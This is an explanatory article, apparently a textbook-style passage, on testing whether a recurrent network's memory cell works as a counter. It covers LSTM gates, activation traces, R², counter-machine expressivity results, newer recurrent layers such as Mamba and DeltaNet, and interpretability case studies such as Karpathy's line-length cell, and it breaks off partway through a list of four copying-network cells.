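# Testing whether a recurrent network's memory cell is a counter

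## Recurrent networks and their memory cells

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence, such as the characters of a text or the samples of a sound recording, one item at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called its state, from each item to the next. This vector holds everything the network retains from what it has read. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in the state, so people have to find out afterwards what they record.

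Sometimes a single number in a recurrent network's state seems to record something simple. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They found numbers that switched on inside quotation marks, and one that appeared to count the characters in the current line. Weights that make a number behave this way can be set by hand, but in 2015 it was an open question whether ordinary training on real text would ever produce them. A harder question is whether such a number really holds a count or only appears to on the texts examined.

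Knowing whether a cell is a counter has practical uses. If an engineer knows that a network breaks lines at the right width by counting characters in one place, they can predict how it will handle a line four times longer than any in the training data, and they know where to look when lines break in the wrong place. Tests of the output alone show only how the network behaved on the inputs tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. It counts the 2015 work among the early modern efforts, when researchers inspected neurons by hand and described what they saw, and reports more recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce. A claim about a counter suits that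 standard unusually well because it specifies the number that should appear at every step.

### How the network reads a sequence

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write the whole process as one function R, which takes the current item x_t and the previous state h_{t−1} and returns the new state:

```
h_t = R(x_t, h_{t−1})
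```

The network applies the same R at every step. The starting state h_0 is usually a vector of zeros, and the items are also entered as vectors. In a two-letter alphabet, a might be (1, 0) and b might be (0, 1).

The first two states are h_1 = R(x_1, h_0) and h_2 = R(x_2, R(x_1, h_0)), and later states follow the same pattern. Each state is a fixed function of the prefix, which is the sequence of items read so far. Two sequences that begin with the same t items therefore leave the network in the same state after item t, whatever follows. For example, the state after "aab" is the same whether the next letters are "ab" or "bbbb". Much of the testing relies on this property, called the prefix property.

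A recurrent network's state depends only on the text read so far, which limits what a number in the state can represent. The network could store the exact number of characters since the last line break, but it can at best guess how many remain until the next one, because two texts with the same beginning may break at different places. This property also makes complete tests feasible on small alphabets. There are 1,024 ten-letter strings over a and b, and running the network once on each produces every state it can reach in one to ten steps.

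The property holds only under certain conditions, which for PyTorch, a widely used software library, can be drawn from its documentation page *LSTM*. The starting state defaults to zeros, but the user may supply another. If the user cuts a long text into pieces and carries the state across the cuts, the prefix includes the earlier pieces. A bidirectional network also reads the sequence backward, so its output at each step depends on the whole sequence. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some outputs between layers during training, has to be off. According to the page, PyTorch's recurrent network functions are also not deterministic on some versions of Nvidia's software.

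### The LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997, and Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 1999. An LSTM carries two vectors, c and h, from one step to the next. Each number in c is a memory cell, or cell.

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)       input gate
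o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)    candidate value
c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t                new cell value
h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)                        what the cell shows
```

W, U and b are the weights learned in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The products in the last two lines are computed cell by cell, so each cell has its own gates.

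A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a cell the network keeps, writes or outputs. The forget gate multiplies the old value, so despite its name, 1 means that the cell keeps everything and 0 that it loses everything. The input gate sets how much of the candidate value, which lies between -1 and 1, is added to the cell. The output gate sets how much of the cell's value, after tanh is applied, appears in h_t. The network uses h_t to make its prediction and to compute all the gates at the next step. A cell whose output gate is 0 is therefore temporarily hidden from the rest of the network, but it keeps its value.

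The plus sign in the fifth line makes counting possible. The cell's old value passes to the next step through only a multiplication and an addition, with no tanh, so when the forget gate is at 1, whatever enters the cell stays there. Karpathy and colleagues looked for such cells in their trained networks by recording how often each gate was above 0.9. They found several forget gates that were above it almost all the time, and describe their cells as "nearly perfect integrators". The threshold is lenient, since a gate that stays at 0.91 passes it even though the cell loses about 60 percent of its contents in ten steps.

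### A cell that counts, worked by hand

Take a single cell that should add 1 for each a and ignore each b. Weiss and colleagues give the gate settings for such a job. To count, the forget and input gates both stand at 1 and the candidate value is +1, or −1 for counting down. To ignore an item, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate drops to 0. Setting both gates to 0 resets the cell to zero, which this example does not need. On the string "aabab", starting from c_0 = 0, the cell goes through these values:

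| Step | Item | f_t | i_t | g_t | o_t | f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t | c_t | h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1·0 + 1·1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1·1 + 1·1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1·2 + 0·1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| 4 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1·2 + 1·1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| 5 | b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1·3 + 0·1 | 3 | 0.995 |

The candidate value at a b could be anything, since the input gate multiplies it by 0.

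The last column shows why it is safer to examine c_t than h_t. Both rise with the count, but tanh flattens the upper end, so counts of 10 and 11 would differ in h_t only in the ninth decimal place. The same flattening affects pictures of tanh(c_t), such as the text samples that Karpathy and colleagues coloured. A network that counts in small steps, say 0.02 per item, is less affected because tanh is nearly linear near zero.

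Real gates never quite reach 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. Suppose the weights give σ an input of +5 for an open gate and −5 for a closed one, and give the candidate's tanh an input of +3. The gates are then 0.9933 and 0.0067, and the candidate is 0.9951. On "aabab" the cell takes the values 0.99, 1.97, 1.96, 2.94 and 2.93. The values still form a staircase, but its flat parts slope slightly downwards, and after five letters the cell is 0.07 below the correct count of 3. This error, called drift, builds up when a counter's steps are not exactly equal or its memory leaks.

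### Traces, counters and position trackers

A cell's activation trace is the sequence of values it takes at each step as the network reads its input. In the ideal example, the trace is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3.

A counter is a cell that, between resets, changes by a fixed step when a given event occurs and otherwise stays the same. Its value between resets is c_t = c_{t−1} + k e_t, where k is the step and e_t is 1 if the event occurs at step t and 0 if it does not. The step need not be 1, and the starting value need not be 0. A cell with the trace 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 on "aabab" starts from 1.1 and drops by 0.3 at each a, so it counts the a's just as well as the cell in the table. A reset returns the cell to its starting value. For example, a cell that counts the characters in a line must reset at the line break.

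A position tracker is a counter that counts every input item, so it records how far the network has read. The cell in the table becomes one if its input gate stays at 1 throughout, which gives the trace 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A counter of some frequent event is easy to mistake for a position tracker, and vice versa, because both rise as the text goes on. In ordinary prose, for example, the number of spaces so far is close to a fixed fraction of the number of characters so far, so a cell that tracks one will roughly track the other.

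### R², with four points

The usual measure of how well a trace fits a hypothesis is R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted straight-line or linear formula accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, fit the line that makes the squared errors as small as possible, add up those squared errors, and compare them with the squared distances of the values from their own mean:

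```
R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)
```

If we wrongly assumed that the cell tracks position, we would fit a line from position to cell value. In the first four steps of the example, the positions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the cell's values are 1, 2, 2, 3, so the best-fitting line is 0.5 + 0.6 × position.

| Position | Cell | Line | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean (2) |
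|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 0.20 | 2 |

So R² = 1 − 0.20/2 = 0.9, a high score for the false hypothesis that the cell tracks position. The true hypothesis, that it tracks the number of a's so far, gives an R² of 1, but a researcher who had thought only of position might well have stopped at 0.9.

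R² doesn't depend on the size or direction of a counter's steps, because the line may have any slope and any starting point. The cell that goes down by 0.3 therefore also scores 1 against the number of a's. This agrees with the definition of a counter, which fixes neither the size nor the direction. A drawback is that small leaks barely affect R² either. The drifting version of the cell scores 0.99998 against the number of a's on these four steps.

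### Other recurrent networks, old and current

In networks other than the LSTM there is usually no separate vector c, and the state is h alone. A hidden unit is one dimension of the state of any recurrent network, LSTM or not. The plain network, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, has the update

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)
```

and the ReLU network replaces tanh with a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone:

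```
h_t = max(0, W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)
```

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, dates from 2014. It blends the old state with a new proposal:

```
h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t tanh(W x_t + U (r_t h_{t−1}) + b)
```

Here z_t and r_t are gates, computed with σ as in the LSTM. The gate z_t sets how much of the proposal replaces the old state, and r_t sets how much of the old state goes into the proposal. Karpathy and colleagues write the equation as above, but Weiss and colleagues multiply the old state by z_t and the proposal by 1 − z_t, so a gate value of 1 replaces the old state in the first paper and keeps it in the second. The units of a tanh network or a GRU stay between −1 and 1, whereas a ReLU unit or an LSTM cell can grow past any fixed value, and this difference determines which of them can count without limit.

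Large language models again include recurrent layers, mostly alternating with attention layers, which access the earlier text directly. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, 69 of the 93 layers are of a recurrent type called Kimi Delta Attention (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*).

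The state in these layers affects the model's output. Afendulev and colleagues had small versions of two such models read an instruction to answer in a certain language, then deleted everything the attention layers had stored and kept only the recurrent state. The models still answered in the requested language 70 to 80 percent as often as the intact models, but they could no longer look up a single item from a list they had read.

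Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, give the general form of the update in such layers:

```
H_i = A(x_i) H_{i−1} + B(x_i)
```

The state H is now a matrix, and A and B depend on the layer's current input. The prefix property carries over because attention in these models doesn't use later positions, but the memory cell with its own three gates doesn't carry over.

Some large networks are closer to the old design. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained adapted LSTMs and GRUs with 7 billion parameters that matched transformers of similar size at predicting text. Unlike in a standard LSTM, the input gate in their LSTM always equals 1 minus the forget gate. It therefore can't use the setting that added 1 for each a in "aabab", which requires both gates to be 1.

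## Which networks can keep a count in one cell

A network's update equation limits what its traces can look like, so it helps to work out what the architecture allows before plotting them. For example, a unit whose value stays between −1 and 1 cannot keep rising by equal steps indefinitely, even if the network handles long texts well.

Researchers saw differences between architectures years before they could explain them. A common test was the language a^n b^n, whose strings are some number of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aaabbb". A network reading such a string letter by letter must keep track of the number of a's to predict where the string ends. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, showed that plain recurrent networks can learn tasks of this sort. In some of these networks, the path of the whole state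 encoded the count, and small displacements of that path carried information. In the same year, Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported that LSTMs did better and also learned a^n b^n c^n, which to their knowledge no recurrent network had learned before. A year later, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, reported that the trained networks generally used two cells as counters, one to compare the a's with the b's and one to compare the b's with the c's.

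### The k-counter machine

Weiss and colleagues explained the difference in 2018 by comparing recurrent networks with counter machines, which Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg had studied in 1968. They assume the network performs one step per item and its numbers have limited precision. Without these limits every architecture looks equally powerful, because a recurrent network with unlimited time and precision can simulate any computer. In the proof of that older result, the network stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number, but a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 symbols.

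The simplified k-counter machine is a finite-state automaton, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states, with k whole-number counters added. Each item it reads determines whether each counter goes up by 1, goes down by 1, resets to 0 or stays the same. The machine then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the item and whether each counter is 0. It can check only whether a counter is 0, so it cannot distinguish a 5 from a 6. After the last item, it accepts or rejects the string based on its state and which counters are 0.

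A machine can recognize a^n b^n with one counter. Each a adds 1 and each b subtracts 1. The machine's three states record whether it is reading a's, is reading b's, or has failed because an a came after a b. On "aabb" the counter goes through 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the machine accepts. The machine needs two counters for a^n b^n c^n. Each a adds 1 to the first, each b subtracts 1 from the first and adds 1 to the second, and each c subtracts 1 from the second. On "aabbcc" the pair goes through (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

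Counters cannot store the order of what the machine has read. Suppose it must recognise strings such as "abbxbba", in which the part after x is the reverse of the part before it. After n letters each counter lies between −n and n, so a machine with q states and k counters can be in at most q(2n + 1)^k different situations, but there are 2^n strings of n a's and b's. With three states and one counter, that makes 39 situations for 64 strings at n = 6. At least two strings must therefore leave the machine in the same situation. It will then give both the same answer for any continuation, even one that is right for only one of them.

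### Gate settings for an LSTM

An LSTM can use any of its cells as a counter of this kind, because the gate settings given earlier for the "aabab" cell cover every change the machine makes to a counter: both gates at 1 to add or subtract, only the forget gate at 1 to keep the count, and both at 0 to reset it. To compare the counter with 0, the network opens the output gate and reads tanh(c_t), which is 0 for a count of 0 and at least 0.76 in size for any other whole number. Comparing two large counts is much harder, because tanh makes them nearly equal. A network that has to check that there are as many b's as a's is therefore more likely to use one cell that rises and falls than two cells that rise separately.

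All these settings lie at the ends of the gates' ranges, so training only has to make the weights large. For example, an input-gate weight of +10 for the letter a and a bias of −5 give σ an input of +5 at an a and −5 at any other letter. Larger weights of the same signs work better.

The gates and the candidate also depend on h_{t−1}, so the counted event can depend on context. Weiss and colleagues mention an LSTM that learned a^n b a^n, where each a must raise the count before the b and lower it after. Their simplified machine cannot do this because its counter updates depend only on the current letter. In real text, the counted event might be a space outside quotation marks.

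The authors also trained LSTMs with ten cells and GRUs with ten units on both languages. In the LSTMs' traces, one cell clearly rose and fell with the letters of a^n b^n, and two did so for a^n b^n c^n, although the counts drifted on long strings. The GRUs' traces had no pattern as clear.

### Why a ReLU network needs two units

A ReLU unit can grow without limit but can't go below 0, so it can lose count when it subtracts. Suppose a unit adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. On "bbaa" its value goes 0, 0, 1, 2, when it should end at 0 because the letters balance. Weiss and colleagues therefore give each counter two units. One counts the additions, the other counts the subtractions, and the network compares their difference with 0. On "bbaa" both units end at 2, so the difference is 0.

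One ReLU unit is enough to keep a count that only goes up, such as the number of characters read. For a quantity that goes up and down, such as bracket depth, the hypothesis should be about the difference between two units, because either unit alone will seem to count only the opening brackets or only the closing ones.

A ReLU unit also has no forget gate that can saturate near 1, so it needs a weight of exactly 1 from itself to itself to keep its value. At 0.99 its value decays, and at 1.01 anything added early on has grown about 145-fold after 500 steps. This sensitivity to the weight is related to why such networks are hard to train.

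### The limit on tanh networks and GRUs

A tanh unit can imitate a counter near 0, where tanh is almost a straight line. Give it a weight of 1 to itself and let each a add 0.01:

```
h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} + 0.01)
```

After 10 a's the unit holds 0.099, which is nearly right. After 20 it holds 0.187, and it never exceeds about 0.305, where tanh subtracts as much at each step as the letter adds. Training can make the steps small enough for the lengths in the training data, but longer strings push the unit out of the range where its steps are nearly equal.

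Using several tanh units as the digits of a binary number does not solve the problem. Weiss and colleagues take three units, read a positive value as 1 and a negative value as 0, and require the number to go up by 1 at every a. The input to tanh is U h + b, where h is the current state and b includes the effect of the letter. The states for 3 (binary 011) and 4 (100) are opposites, (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), so adding their two tanh inputs cancels the U h terms and leaves 2b. The next numbers, 4 (100) and 5 (101), both have 0 as their middle digit, so the middle entry of b must be negative. But 1 (001) and 6 (110) are also opposites, and the numbers after them, 2 (010) and 7 (111), both have 1 in the middle, so the same entry must also be positive, which is impossible. Extra units might avoid this conflict for a counter that only goes up, but Weiss and colleagues prove that they do not help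 if one letter must raise the number and another lower it.

The GRU's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a proposal between −1 and 1, so it cannot leave that range either. The adapted 7-billion-parameter LSTMs mentioned earlier have the same limit because their input and forget gates are tied. A GRU can still count within that range, for example by halving a unit's value at each a. With z_t at 0.5 and a proposal of 0, the unit's trace is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. The logarithm of this trace is a straight line, but the differences between successive values soon become too small to use, and after about 150 halvings a 32-bit number is 0. No gate setting doubles the value again, so the network would need a second unit to count down. The gate must also stay at exactly 0.5, which is harder to learn and maintain than a value at the end of its range.

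Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, turned these observations into bounds. He multiplies all of a network's weights by an ever larger number, until every gate is at 0 or 1 and every candidate value at −1 or +1, and counts the different values the state can take after n items. An LSTM cell starts with one possible value, and each item can add at most two more, one above the highest so far and one below the lowest. That makes at most 2n + 1 values for one cell and (2n + 1)^k for k cells. A tanh unit has two possible values and a GRU unit has three, however long the text is. In this idealisation, tanh networks and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages, the ones a finite-state automaton can recognise without counters.

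For LSTMs the result is an upper bound. Any language they recognise in this sense is a real-time log-space language, meaning that a machine can recognise it in one pass using a number of bits of memory that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. One cell needs about 11 bits for 1,000 items and about one more for each doubling. Merrill originally wrote "real-time counter languages" but changed it because whether the claim was true depended on how that term was defined. The bound excludes the language of strings followed by a marker and their own reversal, the same kind of task that the counter machine cannot do. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, later ranked more architectures by the size of their memory and by whether a weighted finite-state machine can describe their update, and proved that no such machine can describe the LSTM's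 update.

Merrill's experiment shows that trained networks can do more than his idealisation allows. He trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next letter of a^n b^n c, with n up to 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. The tanh network, the GRU and the LSTM all got at least 99.9 percent of the letters right. When he added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step, the LSTM stayed at 99.9 percent, but the tanh network fell to 49.9 percent and the GRU to 53.9 percent. A bounded unit can thus hold a count in the thousands if no noise disturbs it. The theory is compatible with a GRU that handles long strings correctly, even one with a unit that follows the count over the lengths tested.

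### What imperfect gates do to a count

Suppose a cell's forget gate stands at f, slightly below 1, and each counted item adds v. Starting from 0, the cell holds v after one item, v + fv after two and v + fv + f²v after three. After n items the sum is

```
c_n = v (1 − f^n) / (1 − f)
```

and as n grows it approaches a ceiling of v/(1 − f). With v = 1 the formula gives these values:

| Items counted | f = 0.99 | f = 0.999 |
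|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 95.2 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 181.4 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 393.6 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 1,000 |

Over a long run of counted items, the trace bends and levels off. At f = 0.99, the bend is easy to miss in the first 50 items because a straight line still fits with an R² of about 0.996, even though the cell is already more than ten counts too low. The ceiling depends strongly on the gate's weights. If the input to σ is z, the ceiling is v(1 + e^z), so z = 4.6 gives a ceiling of about 100 steps and z = 6.9 gives about 1,000.

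A leaking cell also loses value when it should stay constant. Its value falls from 39.5 to 14.5 over the next 100 ignored items, quickly at first and then more slowly. An input gate that fails to close completely also makes the value drift during ignored items, but the change per item is the same at any count if the candidate value stays the same. Comparing the drift at a low and a high count can therefore distinguish the two faults.

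A cell that counts up and then down may have steps of unequal size. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 at each a and falls by only 0.98 at each b, which leaves 0.01n after n of each. The plotted value rises and falls in straight lines but ends above 0, by 0.5 at n = 50 and by 0.98, the size of one b step, at n = 98. At that length, a network that uses the return to 0 to detect the last b would predict one b too many.

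Leaking has the opposite effect, because the a's came earlier and their contribution has faded more. With f = 0.99 and steps of exactly +1 and −1, a cell that reads 50 a's and then 50 b's returns to 0 after about 33 b's and ends at −15.6.

| Fault | Run of counted items | Ignored items | After n up, n down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate below 1 | curve that levels off | sinks towards 0, faster from a greater height | below 0 |
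| Input gate not quite closed | straight line | constant slope at any height | 0, if no items were ignored |
| Step up larger than step down | straight line | flat | above 0, in proportion to n |

Unequal steps can help a network recognise the end of the run. Gers and colleagues found that their LSTMs counted up in slightly smaller steps than they counted down. If each a adds 1 to the cell and each b subtracts 1.001, the cell is just below 0 after n a's and n b's. One b earlier it is still above 0 as long as n is at most 1,000, so its sign changes on the nth b. A larger difference between the steps would make the sign easier to read but would lower the largest n for which the method works.

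### Counting in newer recurrent layers

State-space models, such as Mamba, multiply each number in the state by A(x_t) and add B(x_t), which is the general update given earlier for newer recurrent layers. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proved that such a layer can count by setting A to 1 for every item and B to the amount that the item adds or subtracts. Unlike an LSTM's gates, A and B do not depend on the layer's own previous state, so if the event being counted depends on context, a lower layer has to supply that context. In the paper's experiments, Mamba trained on nine counter languages with strings of up to 50 letters learned them perfectly at those lengths but did worse at 51 to 100, where LSTMs still made no mistakes.

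Sarrof and colleagues, following Weiss and colleagues, use "finite precision" to mean that the fractional part of a number has a fixed number of bits, while the whole part may have as many as it needs. Real computers limit both. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) treats a fixed total number of bits as a separate case, in which state-space models recognise only regular languages. To recognise a^n b^n c^n at every length, a network needs a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the length. How soon this matters depends on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number can count in ones up to 16,777,216. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models, a counter's trace would rise steadily to 256 and then stay flat, because 257 rounds back to 256.

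Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, compare three current designs by how they write to and erase from their state, which is a matrix. Two of them, xLSTM and Mamba-2, share the update

```
C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t (k_t ⊗ v_t)
```

where v_t is the value to store, k_t is a key that determines where in the matrix it goes, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, f and i are independent, so f can stay near 1 while the layer keeps adding.

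Mamba-2 computes both i and f from one number z, with i = ln(1 + e^z) and f = (1 − σ(z))^a, where a is a learned constant. Therefore f = e^(−a i), so the layer erases more when it writes more. For i = 1 and a = 0.01, f is 0.990 and the count levels off near 100 steps, as in the table of leaking cells. With a = 0 the cell would not leak, but the layer could never reset. The proof by Sarrof and colleagues avoids this conflict because it assumes that A and B can be any smooth functions of the input. Hartl and colleagues liken Mamba-2 to the GRU and expect similar trouble with counting.

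The third design, Gated DeltaNet, first removes part of what it has stored under the current key. If the key has length 1 and stays the same, the value stored under it changes as follows:

```
r_t = f_t (1 − i_t) r_{t−1} + i_t v_t
```

With i at 1, the new value replaces the old one, so a thousand identical events leave the cell with the same value as one event. The layer can imitate a counter over a limited range by taking small steps towards a distant value. With f = 1, i = 0.01 and v = 100, it reproduces the f = 0.99 column above exactly. The factor f is useful for resets. According to *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026), the original DeltaNet lacked it and could not clear its memory quickly.

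Hartl and colleagues trained each design on strings of length 128 and tested it on longer ones. At length 2,048 they measured these accuracies:

| Network | a^n b^n | a^n b^n c^n | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM, matrix layers only | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.763 |
| xLSTM, mixed layers | 0.834 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.241 | 0.443 | 0.366 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.820 | 0.322 | 0.268 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 0.983 | 0.233 | 0.317 |

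xLSTM's developers made the comparison, and most of the results match what they expected from the equations. But a version of Gated DeltaNet, the design that overwrites, got the best score on a^n b^n, so the equation of one layer evidently does not determine what a whole network can do. High accuracy also does not establish that any single number in the state is a counter.

The mixed xLSTM also contains layers with a vector state closer to the old LSTM's, and their gates depend on the previous output. Each of these layers keeps a cell c_t and a running total n_t of its input gate values, and outputs c_t / n_t. If both gates stay at 1 and the candidate is 1 for an a and 0 for anything else, c_t is the number of a's and n_t is the number of items read. The output is then the proportion of a's, so a plot of the output alone would not show that c_t counts them perfectly.

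Some of these layers can also record position without a number that keeps growing. If a layer multiplies a stored value by −1 at each item, the value alternates between two levels and records whether the number of items so far is odd or even. Sarrof and colleagues prove that no state-space model with input-dependent, non-negative multipliers, such as Mamba, can do this at every length. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a related result by Grazzi and colleagues for linear recurrent networks in general. By contrast, *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that two DeltaNet layers can compute the position modulo any even number (the remainder after dividing by it). With a modulus of 8, the output repeats every eight items. A straight line fits this pattern badly, so a search that scores each unit only against the number of items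 read would overlook the unit.

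## Comparing activation traces to form a hypothesis

The architecture limits which traces are possible, but finding out which ones training has produced requires recording them. The first step is to run the trained network on a few sequences and save every cell's value at every time step. For a sequence of T items and a network with D cells, this gives a table of T rows and D columns, and each column is one activation trace. The gates are worth saving too, because they often explain a puzzling trace. PyTorch's standard LSTM function returns h at every time step but c only at the last, so recording the traces of c requires feeding in the items one at a time.

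A steady slope in the trace suggests that the cell responds to every item. A staircase suggests that it counts the items where the trace steps. If the trace keeps jumping back to the same value, the cell probably resets, and the item at the jump is the likely trigger. A change from rising to falling suggests that the network has switched from counting up to counting down.

These shapes can only suggest hypotheses. On the string "aaaa", for example, a cell that tracks position has the same trace as one that counts a's. To tell them apart, the researcher changes one thing in the input, records again, and checks which traces change.

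### What to vary

The table gives the value each of four ideal cells holds at the end of a string. Each cell changes in steps of 1.

| Input | Items read | a's read | a's minus b's | a's since the last b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aabb (starting point) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| aaaabbbb (longer) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| bbaa (different order) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| aaab (different mix) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| aaXbb (delimiter added) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

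Each cell responds to a different set of changes. The position tracker's final value changes when the string gets longer or gains an X. The cell that counts a's responds to the length and the mix, the cell that tracks the difference responds only to the mix, and the last cell responds only to the order. Five short strings are enough to tell these four hypotheses apart, but a real cell may fit none of them.

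The prefix property provides a check on the recording. If two strings have the same first two items, all their traces must agree on those items. If they don't, the recording is wrong, for example because the program carried over the state from the previous string.

Comparing traces from sequences of different lengths shows whether step size depends on sequence length. The prefix property rules out this dependence while the network is still reading, but not once it starts to write an answer. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read up to 20 items and then produce the same number of items. In one GRU, trained on a version of the task with the same symbol in both phases, the state moved along a line during the answer at a rate that depended on the number of items read. Traces from a single length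 would have looked like those of an ordinary counter.

A counter without resets ends at the same value whatever order the items come in. If a cell ends at different values on "aabb" and "bbaa", it may reset at b or store the first letter. It may also leak. With a forget gate of 0.9, a cell that adds 1 for each a ends at 1.54 on "aabb" and 1.90 on "bbaa".

You can distinguish a cell that counts an event from one that tracks position by changing the mix of symbols at a fixed length or by adding items that the network should ignore. Grant and colleagues added such items to the training data for some of their transformers, giving each item before the answer a 20 percent chance of being a meaningless filler. A network's gates may respond unpredictably to a symbol it never saw in training, so it is best to start with changes that resemble the training data.

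In running text, the most useful delimiter is often the line break. If a break is moved ten characters to the right, a cell that counts characters in the line should reset ten steps later, and its activation should keep the same slope until then. If the cell still resets at the old position, it is responding to something else there, such as a full stop.

### The line-length cell

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues had their best LSTMs read text and coloured each character according to one cell's value of tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. This is how they found their line-length cell, which started high after each line break and slowly decayed with every character until the next break. Other cells grew stronger as a block of code was indented further. One of the quotation cells stayed on for about 230 characters, although training could directly adjust the weights only for dependencies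 of up to 100 characters.

The cell is a counter only if it falls in equal steps, and coloured text cannot establish that. Suppose a line break sets a cell to 1 and the forget gate then stays at 0.99 while nothing new enters. After 70 characters the cell has fallen to 0.49, and its steps have shrunk to about half their original size. A true counter that loses 0.0072 per character would end at nearly the same value, and its colours would be hard to tell from those of the decaying cell. Both cells carry information about the distance from the line break, but on a line of 300 characters the decaying cell would level off near 0, while the counter would continue to about −1.2.

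The text also leaves several hypotheses open. Lines in this copy of *War and Peace* break about every 70 characters, so the number of characters since the last break and the number left until the next add up to roughly 70. A cell that estimates the characters left will therefore look like one that counts the characters since the last break. A cell that counts words would show a similar decline.

One way to separate these hypotheses is to wrap the same prose at different widths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer made by Anthropic, using widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the model's internal activity for each number of characters since the last line break. They found that the model represents this count along a curve through about six dimensions, so no single number in that model has the role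 of the 2015 cell.

Karpathy and colleagues measured how well the whole network predicted line breaks. It gave them clearly higher probabilities than a statistical model that saw only the previous 20 characters, which usually did not include the last break. The network must therefore retain some information about the distance from the last break, and the researchers thought the cell "particularly well-tuned" for this task. But they did not report how closely the cell's value followed the count, on how many lines it failed, whether another hypothesis fitted better, or how altering the cell changed the predictions.

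### The four cells of a copying network

Cherry-picking a cell is easier to avoid when the network has only a few. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) studied how translation networks produce sentences of suitable length without any special mechanism for it. They began with a toy version, in which one LSTM reads a string of a's and b's and passes its state to a second LSTM, which must reproduce the string. With four cells, the system learned the task from 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters.

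The authors then had it read many different strings and recorded the four cell values at the end of each. In one scatter plot, they placed every string according to its values in cells 1 and 2, and in another according to cells 3 and 4. This is a comparison across sequences at a fixed moment, where the coloured text had shown one sequence over time. They read the cells as follows:

- Cell 1 holds the approximate length with a minus sign. A string of length 7 may give −6.99.
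- Cell 2 holds the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a.
- Cell 3 describes the beginning of the string. A value below 1 means that it starts with b, and otherwise the value is the number of a's before the first b.
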